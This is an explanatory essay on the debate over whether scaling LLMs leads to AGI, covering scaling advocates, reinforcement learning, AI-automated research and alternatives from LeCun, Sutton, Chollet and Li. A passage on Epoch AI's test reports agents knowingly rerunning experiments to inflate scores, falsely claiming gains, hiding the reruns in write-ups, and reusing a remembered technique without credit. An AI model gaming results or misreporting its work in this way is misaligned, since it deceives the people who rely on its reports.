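LLMs seem to fit the argument of Sutton's essay very well, since they learned grammar from text and replaced systems that linguists had worked on for decades. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that his view of scaling was basically the same as Sutton's. But the text LLMs learn from is also human knowledge, in enormous quantities, so Sutton and others use the essay to argue against LLMs. On their reading, a system that learns from its own experience will eventually overtake one that learns from what people have written.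 The supply of text is already a practical concern. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that, after 2028, internet data will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress.

Reinforcement learning complicates both readings. A model that learns from its own attempts at a problem is closer to what Sutton recommended, but people still choose the problems and write the programs that grade the answers. Anthropic has thousands of these training environments, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Sutton's essay is about which methods win in the long run, and a winning method can still fall short of general intelligence, so it can't settle whether LLMs will be enough.

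### Amodei, Hassabis, Sutskever and Karpathy

Amodei has the most confidence in the present approach. He told Patel that since 2017 he had believed that clever new techniques matter much less than computation, plenty of varied data, long training, and an objective that keeps working at larger scale. He counts both predicting text and reinforcement learning as such objectives.

Amodei's main argument is an analogy with early language models. Those trained on narrow collections of text generalised poorly, and models generalised better when OpenAI trained them on a broad sample of the internet. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise better too as companies extend it from mathematics and programming to many other tasks. He also said that scores rise steadily with the amount of reinforcement learning, much as they did with pretraining. He has since called on the leading companies to pace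 their progress, which suggests he does not expect it to stall soon.

Hassabis wants to push scaling as far as it will go and look for new ideas at the same time. In December 2025 he said scaled-up versions of today's systems would be at least a key component of AGI and might be all of it. But he suspected one or two more breakthroughs would be necessary, because current models can win medals in mathematics competitions and still make elementary mistakes, and they don't keep learning after training.

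Hassabis repeated much of this at Davos in January 2026, where he shared a stage with Amodei. He said programming and mathematics were easier to automate because a computer can check the results, whereas a prediction in chemistry or physics may need an experiment. He also thought that forming a good question or hypothesis was harder than answering one, and that models could not yet do it. Amodei put more weight on models that write code and do AI research, which he expected to speed up development of the next models.

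Sutskever, who did as much as anyone to start the race to scale, now doubts that scale alone will be enough. He told Patel in November 2025 that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and that the field was now returning to research, "just with big computers". He expected a further hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference, but not to transform everything.

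His biggest concern is that models generalise much worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and wins contests. The other practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career. He said today's models resemble the first student because companies design reinforcement learning with the benchmarks in mind. This would explain how a model can score very well on hard tests and still reintroduce an old bug while fixing a new one.

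Some people took Sutskever to mean that progress would stop. He corrected this a few days later, writing that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that something important would still be missing. His company had released no product by August 2026, so there is little evidence of whether its research has found the missing part.

Karpathy's doubts are more practical. In October 2025 he told Patel that it would take about a decade to make agents work like a capable employee or intern. He said they lacked continual learning, could not use a computer well enough, and had other cognitive gaps. He expected each problem to be solvable but difficult. He was also scathing about reinforcement learning, which he described as "sucking supervision through a straw". If a model makes several mistakes before it finds the right answer, training rewards the mistakes too.

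In January 2026 Karpathy wrote that within a few weeks he had gone from writing most of his code himself to having agents write most of it. He then released autoresearch, software that lets an agent run experiments to improve an AI system, and joined Anthropic in May. He seems much less sceptical of agents than he was in 2025. But he may still hold to his estimate of a decade, because an agent can be very useful for programming and still lack most of the abilities he listed.

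Amodei and Sutskever disagree mainly about whether reinforcement learning on many kinds of task makes a model good at tasks it was not trained on. If it does, Amodei is probably right. If it mostly improves the model on the tasks in its training, companies will have to keep adding tasks, and Sutskever has the stronger case. Scores on tasks that companies have not trained for are therefore better evidence on this question than another record in mathematics.

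### What reinforcement learning changed

The largest gains since 2024 have come from reinforcement learning on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Companies can also get better answers from a trained model by using more computation to generate longer reasoning before each answer.

OpenAI's models show how much this can add. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a composite measure of ability. Another reasoning model, o3, scored 149 with roughly the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 because OpenAI had put more into its pretraining, but it scored only 137.

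The effect looks similar outside OpenAI. Ivanov compared reasoning models whose weights anyone can download in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among models with the same pretraining loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose 52% as fast as the best scores overall. This suggests that about half of recent progress has come from something other than better text prediction, though the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 35% to 75%, and closed models may differ.

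Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether AI progress had sped up overall. Progress accelerated on three of its four measures after reasoning models arrived: the Epoch Capabilities Index, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and the length of software tasks that agents can complete. Reasoning models improved about two to three times as fast as other models on these measures. Epoch AI cautions that all three depend heavily on mathematics and programming, where companies have concentrated their training.

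Progress on the fourth measure, WeirdML, did not speed up. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code for an unusual machine-learning problem, without outside tools. Companies had not focused their reinforcement learning on this kind of test, so Sutskever could fairly cite the result as a sign of poor generalisation. But the models did keep improving, and Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

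Some evidence supports Amodei too. An experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad without tools or internet access. It wrote its proofs in ordinary language, which a program can't mark as easily as a numerical answer. Willison reports in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* that Alexander Wei, who announced the result, said OpenAI had not used a narrow method designed for the competition. The result does extend reinforcement learning, though mathematics is still close to the areas where companies have trained hardest.

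### Did progress stall?

By late 2024 many people were predicting a plateau, and at a conference that December Sutskever said that pretraining as researchers knew it would end because there was only one internet. OpenAI's models were in fact improving only slowly at predicting text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 through 2025. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, was barely better at predicting text. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model.

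Reinforcement learning more than made up for slow progress in pretraining, so people who concluded that AI would stop improving were wrong. Since February 2026, pretraining loss has been falling quickly again, by about 0.156 a year, which is seven times as fast as before. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, sees this as confirmation that pretraining never reached a limit and had just become boring compared with reinforcement learning.

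The sudden change may be partly an artefact of measurement. OpenAI switched to a different way of dividing text into tokens after GPT-4, and it measured the losses on a small sample of its own code. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the measurement explains the curve's shape. A company that added more code to its training data would also lower its model's loss on code without necessarily making the model better at anything else. But the same models also improved greatly in mathematics and cybersecurity, so measurement is unlikely to explain the whole change.

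It is harder to say whether the recovery supports scaling. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training computation instead of release dates. Without that chart, outsiders can't tell how much of the recovery came from larger training runs and how much from better methods. If it came mostly from better methods, Sutskever could claim it as a success for research.

Critics have had to retreat, at least in mathematics. After an OpenAI result earlier in 2026, The Intrinsic Perspective reasonably asked "why aren't tons more math problems falling right now?" By November, 杨 reports, OpenAI's models were solving one long-open problem after another. These results don't refute Sutskever's narrower claim that progress will continue but something important will still be missing, though that claim is difficult to test until somebody specifies what is missing.

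### Pachocki's yardstick and Kaplan's reply

Pachocki published the prediction losses of OpenAI's models because he wanted the leading companies to adopt perplexity as a shared measure of progress. He argues that most AI techniques only harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a vast amount of data. If he is right, improvements in prediction are the best warning of surprising new abilities. He proposed that companies agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only after reaching a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

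*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that he listed four weaknesses of the proposal himself. Losses are hard to compare between companies, they don't correspond to practical tests, they leave out progress after pretraining, and nobody knows the lowest loss a model can reach, which is the E in the Chinchilla formula. Near that floor, a tiny fall in loss might bring a large gain in ability, so a limit that looked cautious could turn out to be reckless.

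Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explains why loss per token is hard to compare between companies. Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models have the same total loss of 12 on a sentence. If one divides the sentence into 10 tokens and the other into 15, their average losses per token are 1.2 and 0.8. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, but companies would also have to use the same test text.

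Kaplan, a pioneer of scaling laws and by then Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve and called the measure an excellent research tool, but objected to using it as a limit. Loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, so a cap on it would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Companies could also easily cheat by changing their training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable.

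Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z and so never produces it. Its loss on any text containing a Z is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would easily catch this trick but might miss a subtler one.

Finally, Kaplan objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training environments contributed to some recent incidents. He would also track how capable finished models are, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

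Pachocki and Kaplan both accept that models are still improving, but they disagree about why. Pachocki mostly credits pretraining and says later training draws out abilities the model already has. Kaplan's examples show how much later training can add when pretraining hardly changes. Both could be right if reinforcement learning works better on a stronger base model, as Raschka thinks. A company that had exhausted one kind of training might then still improve its models with the other.

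### Could AI find what is missing?

Some researchers think today's methods don't need to reach general intelligence by themselves. If Hassabis is right that AGI needs another idea or two, models that were good enough at AI research might find those ideas, and scaling would then lead to AGI indirectly. Someone can therefore doubt that scaling up current approaches will yield AGI, as three quarters of respondents to the AAAI survey did, and still expect AGI fairly soon.

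Chan and colleagues make the most careful case for taking this possibility seriously. They include Pachocki but also Hinton and Bengio, who doubted in 2021 that scaling would be enough. Their paper is mainly about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that years of progress take months or less. Finding a missing idea would not require such a large speedup.

Chan and colleagues first argue that AI could greatly expand the research workforce. The leading companies employ only thousands of human researchers. OpenAI can generate around 10 trillion tokens a day, and a model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task that might take a person a working day. At that rate, OpenAI's models could do 20 million researcher-days of work every day, if they were as good as expert researchers and cost no more to run than models do now. Chan and colleagues allow that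 this estimate could be ten times too high or too low.

More workers don't guarantee faster progress, since ideas become harder to find and researchers duplicate each other's work. Chan and colleagues describe this balance with a number, r. If r is below 1, progress fades even after AI has taken over all the research. If r is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. A study they cite gives central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, though two of the three uncertainty ranges extend below 1.

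That study's averages imply that each doubling in the quality of AI software takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times faster than at the start. This calculation assumes that AI has fully automated the research and that nothing else slows progress.

There are many possible obstacles. Researchers need computers for their experiments, methods that work on small models sometimes fail on large ones, and some tasks may be hard to automate. Training a large model can also take three months or more. In the calculation above, the ninth doubling would take only about two weeks, so most of the later improvements would have to come without training a new model from scratch. Chan and colleagues suggest repeatedly improving an existing model but don't know how much progress that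 can produce.

Ord (2026) works out the mathematics of this delay in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He calls the time from one AI system to its improved successor the generation time. Growth can head towards infinity within a finite period, as it does in some economic models, only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Progress could still accelerate for a while with a fixed generation time. Ord's analysis therefore weakens the case for the most extreme explosion much more than the case that AI could help find a missing idea.

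If AGI needs a new paradigm, the quality of AI's research matters more than its speed. According to Anthropic figures that Chan and colleagues cite, AI did 1% of the company's research and development with only broad direction from people in March 2026, and 26% in August. But Anthropic said in June that Claude could handle incremental work between major paradigm shifts, according to The Decoder, and such work may not be enough to find a new paradigm. In July, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 had not reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026).

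*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes an AI system, The AI Scientist, that chose a research idea, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed the first round of review at a workshop of a major machine-learning conference. But the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so passing shows competence more than originality.

Epoch AI set a harder test in October 2026. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way of training a model after pretraining. Each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Both agents had finished training too early to know about it.

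Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, or 35% on a generous reading that ignores how much its method slowed training. It seems to have done this by copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance, although the agent claimed it had. Both agents also reran nearly identical experiments to get better scores by chance, and their reasoning showed they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out.

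This result gives little support to the idea that current models can find what is still missing for AGI, because the technique they failed to match came from an ordinary good paper, not a new paradigm. But the test covered only one task, on a small budget by the standards of a frontier lab, where people can also steer the agents and discard bad results. Owen and Bye say progress has been exceptionally fast, and they plan to repeat the test.

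Owen and Bye also tried newer models that had probably seen the original paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the technique from memory, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to do the same but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original result. Fable 5 also fell short, even when given the text of the paper, so these agents had trouble both coming up with a good idea and carrying it out.

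## What do critics of language models want to build instead?

LeCun, Sutton, Chollet and Li all doubt that predicting text is enough for general intelligence, but they disagree about what it leaves out. LeCun wants AI to predict how the physical world will behave, and Sutton wants it to learn from the results of its own actions. Chollet wants it to pick up new skills from very few examples. Li wants it to understand three-dimensional space.

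### LeCun's joint-embedding architecture

LeCun often compares AI with children. In a 2024 interview excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, he said that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours and a ten-year-old can clear the table and fill the dishwasher at the first attempt. No robot learned that fast, which he attributes partly to training on text. In his talks he estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry some two million bytes a second, or roughly 10^14 bytes in total. A very large LLM is trained on about the same amount of data, as text that would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read.

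Most of those bytes repeat each other, since each moment of vision looks much like the last, but LeCun thinks the repetition helps because a system can only learn to predict something that has regularities. In a February 2025 talk quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said AI needs consistent memory, world models learned from the senses, and the ability to plan actions towards an objective.

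Predicting video is harder than predicting text, because much of what happens in a scene is unpredictable. Suppose a ball balanced on a ridge is equally likely to roll left or right. A network trained to minimise the squared error in each pixel does best by drawing a faint ball on each side, even though the real ball will roll only one way. LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) avoids this by predicting a summary of the scene that can leave out unpredictable details.

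The best-documented version comes from LeCun's time at Meta. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a JEPA on more than a million hours of internet video. Training works as follows:

1. A program cuts a video clip into small blocks and hides some of them.
2. A network called the encoder turns the visible blocks into encodings, which are long lists of numbers.
3. A second network, the predictor, takes these encodings and the positions of the hidden blocks, and predicts the encodings of the hidden blocks.
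4. A slowly changing copy of the encoder processes the whole clip and produces the correct encodings. The loss is the average absolute difference between these and the predictions.

Training could reduce this loss to zero in a useless way. If the encoder gave every block the same list of numbers, the predictor would always be right, but the numbers would contain no information about the video. Researchers call this collapse. Assran and colleagues prevent it by making the weights of the copy a running average of the encoder's weights, and by not using the loss to adjust the copy directly. Other methods add a penalty when the encodings of different clips are too similar.

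JEPAs were still difficult to train. French Tech Journal's *V-JEPA 2.1* calls them "notoriously fragile" and reports that LeCun's research team hoped to fix this with *LeWorldModel* (2026), a JEPA that trains stably from raw pixels.

A robot needs to predict what its actions will do. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm and records of the arm's movements. This predictor estimates the encoding of the next scene from the present scene and a proposed movement.

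A person gives the robot a task by supplying a picture of the desired result. The planning program then samples many sequences of movements and predicts where each would lead. It ranks the sequences by the difference between the predicted encoding and the encoding of the goal picture. It keeps those with the smallest difference, samples new ones close to them, and repeats this several times. The robot makes only the first movement of the best sequence, then looks at the scene again and makes a new plan.

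### Do small errors add up?

LeCun's best-known argument against LLMs is that their mistakes accumulate. If every token has a probability e of being an error from which the answer can't recover, the chance of getting through n tokens without one is (1 − e)^n. When e is 0.01, that chance falls from 37% after 100 tokens to about 0.004% after 1,000.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent, and they usually are not. Suppose a model writes 100-token answers and 1% of all its tokens are wrong. If the wrong tokens come in groups of 20, because the model either understands a problem or doesn't, only 5% of the answers contain any errors.

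The formula also assumes that errors are permanent, whereas a reasoning model can notice a mistake and correct it. If it corrects nine out of ten before they do any harm, the effective e falls from 0.01 to 0.001, and the chance of success after 1,000 tokens rises to 37%. This only delays the decline, so a long enough task would still fail. But an agent can also run its program and read the error message as often as needed. The long tasks that agents now complete would be almost impossible if errors accumulated the way LeCun described.

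Errors can also compound in his own architecture. When V-JEPA 2's robot system plans several movements ahead, its predictor works from its own earlier predictions, and Assran and colleagues added a second training loss to reduce the accumulation of errors. The robot also corrects itself by looking at the scene after each movement, much as an agent does by running its code. The argument about compounding errors therefore gives little reason to prefer either architecture.

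LeCun's better argument is that LLMs can't plan because they predict words instead of states of the world. *From Tokens to States* (2026) replies that this confuses a model's output with what it represents internally. For example, OthelloGPT is a small language model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, yet researchers could work out the positions of the pieces from the numbers inside the network. On this view, written reasoning lets an LLM plan further ahead, and a JEPA is a more extreme version of the same kind of system.

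The Othello result refutes the claim that a text model cannot represent a world. But the list of moves completely determines an Othello board, while a recipe contains almost no information about how hard to grip an egg. LeCun could accept the result and still be right that text alone can't teach a machine to work in a kitchen.

### What the robots could do

Assran and colleagues tested their system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data. It used one ordinary camera and had no reward or training for the tasks. In three tests of reaching for a point, it brought the arm to within 4 cm of the target. It also picked up unfamiliar objects and put them down elsewhere in roughly 65% to 80% of attempts. But for these longer tasks, people gave it two extra pictures of intermediate stages, so it did not have to work out that it should grasp the object first.

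Predicting encodings is also much faster than generating video. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) notes that the system needed about 16 seconds to plan each action, while a model that generated video needed about four minutes. Sixteen seconds is still too slow for tasks like catching a falling cup.

LeCun launched AMI Labs in January 2026, and Built In's *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong* reports that the company plans to publish research while developing products. Other researchers are also working on JEPAs. *LeWAM* (2026) describes a JEPA that models actions as well as scenes, and includes tests on a physical robot. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) found that planning with LeWAM improved its average performance across tasks, but planning was slow and somebody still had to specify the goal.

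In October, Constantin (*'I think he's completely deluded'*, 2026) described AMI Labs as building world models for industry. Industry is a sensible place to start, but controlling factory equipment would be weak evidence about general intelligence. The published robot results show that the method works on short tasks with simple objects, which is still far from loading a dishwasher as a ten-year-old can.

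### Sutton and learning from experience

Sutton's criticism would apply to a model trained on video as much as to one trained on text. In his September 2025 interview with Patel, he defined intelligence in terms of achieving goals, and said that predicting what people will write is not a goal in the world because it doesn't change anything there.

Sutton also said that imitation provides no ground truth, or independent standard of what is right. Suppose a medical text tells patients to take a tablet with food. Pretraining makes the model more likely to predict "food" because the author wrote it, and would do so even if the advice harmed patients. Patel suggested that imitation could still give a model useful prior knowledge for reinforcement learning. Sutton disagreed because he sees prior knowledge as a first guess at the truth, and he thinks nothing in pretraining defines what is true.

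Sutton wants to build an agent that relies on reinforcement learning from the start and keeps learning throughout its life. It would have a policy for choosing actions, a value function that estimates future reward, a way of perceiving its situation, and a model of what its actions will cause. So Sutton wants a world model too, but one the agent learns by acting.

Many goals take so long to reach that the reward seems to come too late to learn from. Sutton's answer is temporal-difference learning, which he developed in the 1980s:

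V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the estimated future reward from situation s, and s′ is the situation that follows. The reward just received is r, the step size is α, and γ, when below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 50%, captures a bishop, and then raises its estimate to 70%. The game isn't over, so r is zero. With α at 0.1 and γ at 1, the estimate for the earlier position rises to 52%. The program can also make that capture more likely in future, long before the game ends.

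The best evidence for learning without imitation comes from games. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned Go purely by playing itself and beat the earlier AlphaGo, which had started from human games. But a computer can simulate millions of games of Go exactly, and nobody can do that with hospital patients or new businesses. Rewards are also easier to define in games. *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 essay by Sutton and David Silver, suggests that a health assistant could learn from measurements such as a user's heart rate and sleep. These measurements are grounded in the world, but somebody still has to decide how much each one matters.

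Standard networks have trouble learning over a lifetime. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network on thousands of picture-recognition tasks, one after another. In an early version of the experiments, its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers. The network had lost much of its ability to learn. Resetting a few little-used units at a time largely prevented this, so Sutton has a partial solution that is still deep learning.

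Soon after the interview, Patel replied that imitation and reinforcement learning work well together. AlphaGo became superhuman despite starting from human games, and reasoning models reach results in mathematics that a network starting from random weights would have no chance of reaching. Karpathy objected to Sutton's comparison with animals because a zebra can run soon after birth, so evolution must have supplied a great deal before the animal had any experience. He described pretraining as a crude substitute for evolution.

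Events since then have favoured Patel and Karpathy on this point. Models that began by imitating text have since solved mathematical problems that nobody had solved before, so imitation evidently gave them something useful to build on. But Patel agreed with Sutton that LLMs' inability to keep learning on the job was a serious weakness. How serious it is depends on how much a system with fixed weights can learn by taking notes, which Chollet's latest test measures fairly directly.

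### Chollet's definition and the ARC puzzles

Chollet argued in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill is a poor measure of intelligence because anyone with enough data can train a program to be skilled. If a person learns a new card game in ten minutes and a program needs ten million practice games to play equally well, they have the same skill, but the person learned more efficiently. Chollet defines intelligence as this efficiency, taking into account how much the learner already knew, how much practice it had, and how far the new task differs from the old ones. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* accordingly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

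His ARC-AGI puzzles test this. Each puzzle in the first version shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The rule might be that every shape falls to the bottom and turns red. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

Chollet prefers program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that reproduces all the examples. A program states the rule exactly, so it will work on a new grid if the rule is right. The search is difficult because there are so many possible programs. With 100 basic operations, there are ten billion five-step programs. Chollet therefore wants deep learning to guide the search. If a neural network could narrow the choice to the five most promising operations at each step, only 3,125 programs would be left.

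In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger tried program search without any neural network. Their system solved 13.3% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the harder second version, using about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time on each. When they combined it with the neural system that had won the 2025 competition, the combined system scored 31.5% on the 2026 competition leaderboard. Symbolic search clearly helps, but later systems did far better.

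ARC Prize reported that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 in the 2025 competition was 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a winning score of 91.25% in 2026. The competition limits computing power and doesn't allow internet access, so entrants can't call on the largest commercial models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading entries, which scored 87.2% on the public leaderboard. Its agents run on a compressed open-weight LLM. They write programs that transform the grids and test those programs on the examples, and another agent then revises the answers.

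This is a form of program synthesis, but the LLM proposes the programs and there is no separate search engine. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had already described the best methods as loops that repeatedly improve a program using feedback, and warned that a model's reasoning is limited by what its training covers. Chollet was right that writing and testing programs would help a great deal, but an LLM could learn to do it, as people who believed in LLMs had thought.

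ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small video games with no instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and reach the goal in few moves. The table combines ARC Prize's leaderboard with the standard scores that Faisal reports.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, reasoning kept between moves | ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
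| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |

The two ARC-AGI-3 columns differ in the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also keeps the model's private reasoning and compresses long histories. In July, OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that GPT-5.6 scored badly because the standard harness discarded its reasoning.

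GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another that let it remember its earlier thinking. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) credits the second harness for the result. That title goes too far, since the model reached 62.7% without that software. People also remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so a test that makes a model forget isn't obviously fairer. The standard harness is still better for comparing companies because it treats all their models alike.

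GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of game levels. ARC Prize found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules, written in its own shorthand. This pleased Marcus, who has long argued for using symbols in AI. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he denied that success on these games proved AGI.

Even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model is intelligent by Chollet's definition, because ARC Prize counts the moves a model makes in a game but can't count all the experience that went into its training. A model trained on thousands of similar games might need few moves without being an efficient learner. Keeping the test games hidden stops models from memorising answers, but they can still train on similar games.

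The results weaken Sutton's case that an agent must keep changing its weights. Frieder's agents scored 75.6% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard without training on the test games. They began each game knowing nothing about it, tested guesses in short bursts of moves, and wrote confirmed rules and failed ideas in files. But nobody has shown that files would be enough for a job that takes years to learn, where much of the knowledge is hard to put into words.

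ARC Prize is working on ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to release in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will test whether AI can create new ideas instead of applying known ones. ARC Prize has always said the series is meant to find whatever gap remains between AI and people, though some people will say the new test unfairly changes the standard.

### Li and spatial intelligence

Li thinks LLMs lack an understanding of space, and calls them "wordsmiths in the dark". In her 2025 essay *From Words to Worlds*, she points out that animals could perceive and move long before they could speak. People use their understanding of space to park a car or pour coffee without looking. Scientists use it too. Watson and Crick found the structure of DNA partly by moving metal models around until the pieces fitted.

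Li wrote that the best models for both pictures and text at the time rarely did better than chance at estimating distance, orientation and size. They couldn't find their way through mazes, and generated videos often became incoherent after a few seconds. She blames this partly on models usually converting all their data into a one- or two-dimensional sequence of tokens, which makes it needlessly hard to count the different chairs in a video or remember what a room looked like an hour ago.

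She proposes a world model that can generate worlds with consistent geometry and physics, accept many kinds of input, and predict what happens next when somebody acts. She admits that the field has no training objective as simple and effective as predicting the next word.

Li and LeCun both want to build "world models", but for different purposes. Li's company, World Labs, builds models that produce detailed scenes for people to look at and explore. LeCun considers producing all that detail a waste of effort for a system that needs to plan. Both may be right for their own purposes, since a film-maker needs visual details, such as grass, that a robot carrying a box can usually ignore.

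World Labs' most advanced system is *Atlas*, released in September 2026. It gives each input picture a position in three-dimensional space and generates new views that fit with those pictures. It has to invent whatever lies outside the frame of a single photograph, but with two or three photographs it can usually reconstruct the real scene. World Labs reports that it does this better than specialised systems. It can also produce a minute of high-resolution video along a camera path the user chooses.

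World Labs also wants to use such scenes to train robots. *Fei-Fei Li on Spatial Intelligence and Robotics* (Li, Li and Casado, 2026) discusses the company's purchase of SceniX, which works on simulation. A robot needs data about what happens when it acts, and the internet has much less of that than text. With a good simulator, a robot could practise in a copy of a kitchen before entering the real one.

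The main difficulty with Li's case is that a scene can look right when the physics is wrong. A model may generate a mug that keeps its shape from every angle without representing the mug's weight. Atlas's reconstructions are strong evidence that it represents geometry, but weaker evidence that it understands force, friction or purpose, and they don't show that spatial training improves reasoning in general. Scaling might also solve the problem without a new paradigm. Atlas is itself a transformer, the type of network behind most LLMs, and World Labs says it improves with more training computation.

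Investors have been easier to persuade. The chip company AMD agreed to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion, according to *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li* (Oreskovic, 2026). Li will become AMD's chief scientist, and World Labs (2026) expects the sale to close by the end of the year.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

In July 2026 LeCun and Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, disagreed over whether AI had already passed AGI. Such arguments depend heavily on how AGI is defined. Today's models might meet a definition based on learning unfamiliar computer games but would fail one that included rewiring a house. LeCun dislikes the term altogether because he thinks human intelligence is quite specialised. Each of the four proposals implies more specific predictions, which are easier to test.

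| Proposal | Is it still deep learning? | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun: predict encodings and plan | Yes, with a different training target | A JEPA robot learns unfamiliar household jobs with much less practice than its rivals | Robots based on LLMs or generated video learn them just as quickly |
| Sutton: learn from experience | Yes, if networks can keep learning | An agent that never imitated people becomes expert in a field outside games | Agents with fixed weights and good notes learn long jobs as well as people do |
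| Chollet: search for programs | Partly; a network guides the search | Systems that write programs learn new skills from far less data than those that don't | Models that answer directly, without writing programs, learn just as efficiently |
| Li: model three-dimensional space | Yes | Spatial training makes robots much better in places they have never seen | Ordinary multimodal LLMs reach human level in spatial tasks without it |

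LLMs could also surpass these proposals by adopting their ideas, as they did when they started writing programs to solve Chollet's puzzles. A robot that used an LLM to choose its goals and a JEPA to plan its movements would support LeCun's view of planning, but not his view that LLMs are a dead end.

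## Could existing models be combined into a general intelligence?

Some researchers who doubt that any single model will become generally intelligent think a combination of models might. A robot could, for example, use a trained LLM to choose its goals and a trained JEPA to plan its movements, with each model doing work the other can't. But people use "combination" to mean at least four different things, and success with one may be weak evidence that the others would work.

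| Combination | How the parts work together | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One model with tools, memory and search | Ordinary software runs the model's commands, stores its notes and compares its attempts | A coding agent |
| A neural model and a symbolic engine | The model suggests steps, and the engine checks them or works out what follows | AlphaGeometry, AlphaProof |
| Different trained models | One model's output becomes another's input | An LLM with a world model |
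| Many agents | Agents divide a task, exchange messages and merge their results | OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run |

Real systems often mix these approaches. For example, the agents in a team usually have tools, and one of the tools may be a proof checker.

### Attempts, votes and checkers

The simplest combination is an agent, which is one model inside ordinary software that runs the model's commands and stores its notes. The software can also run the model many times on the same problem, which is a basic form of search. How much the extra attempts help depends on how the software chooses among the answers.

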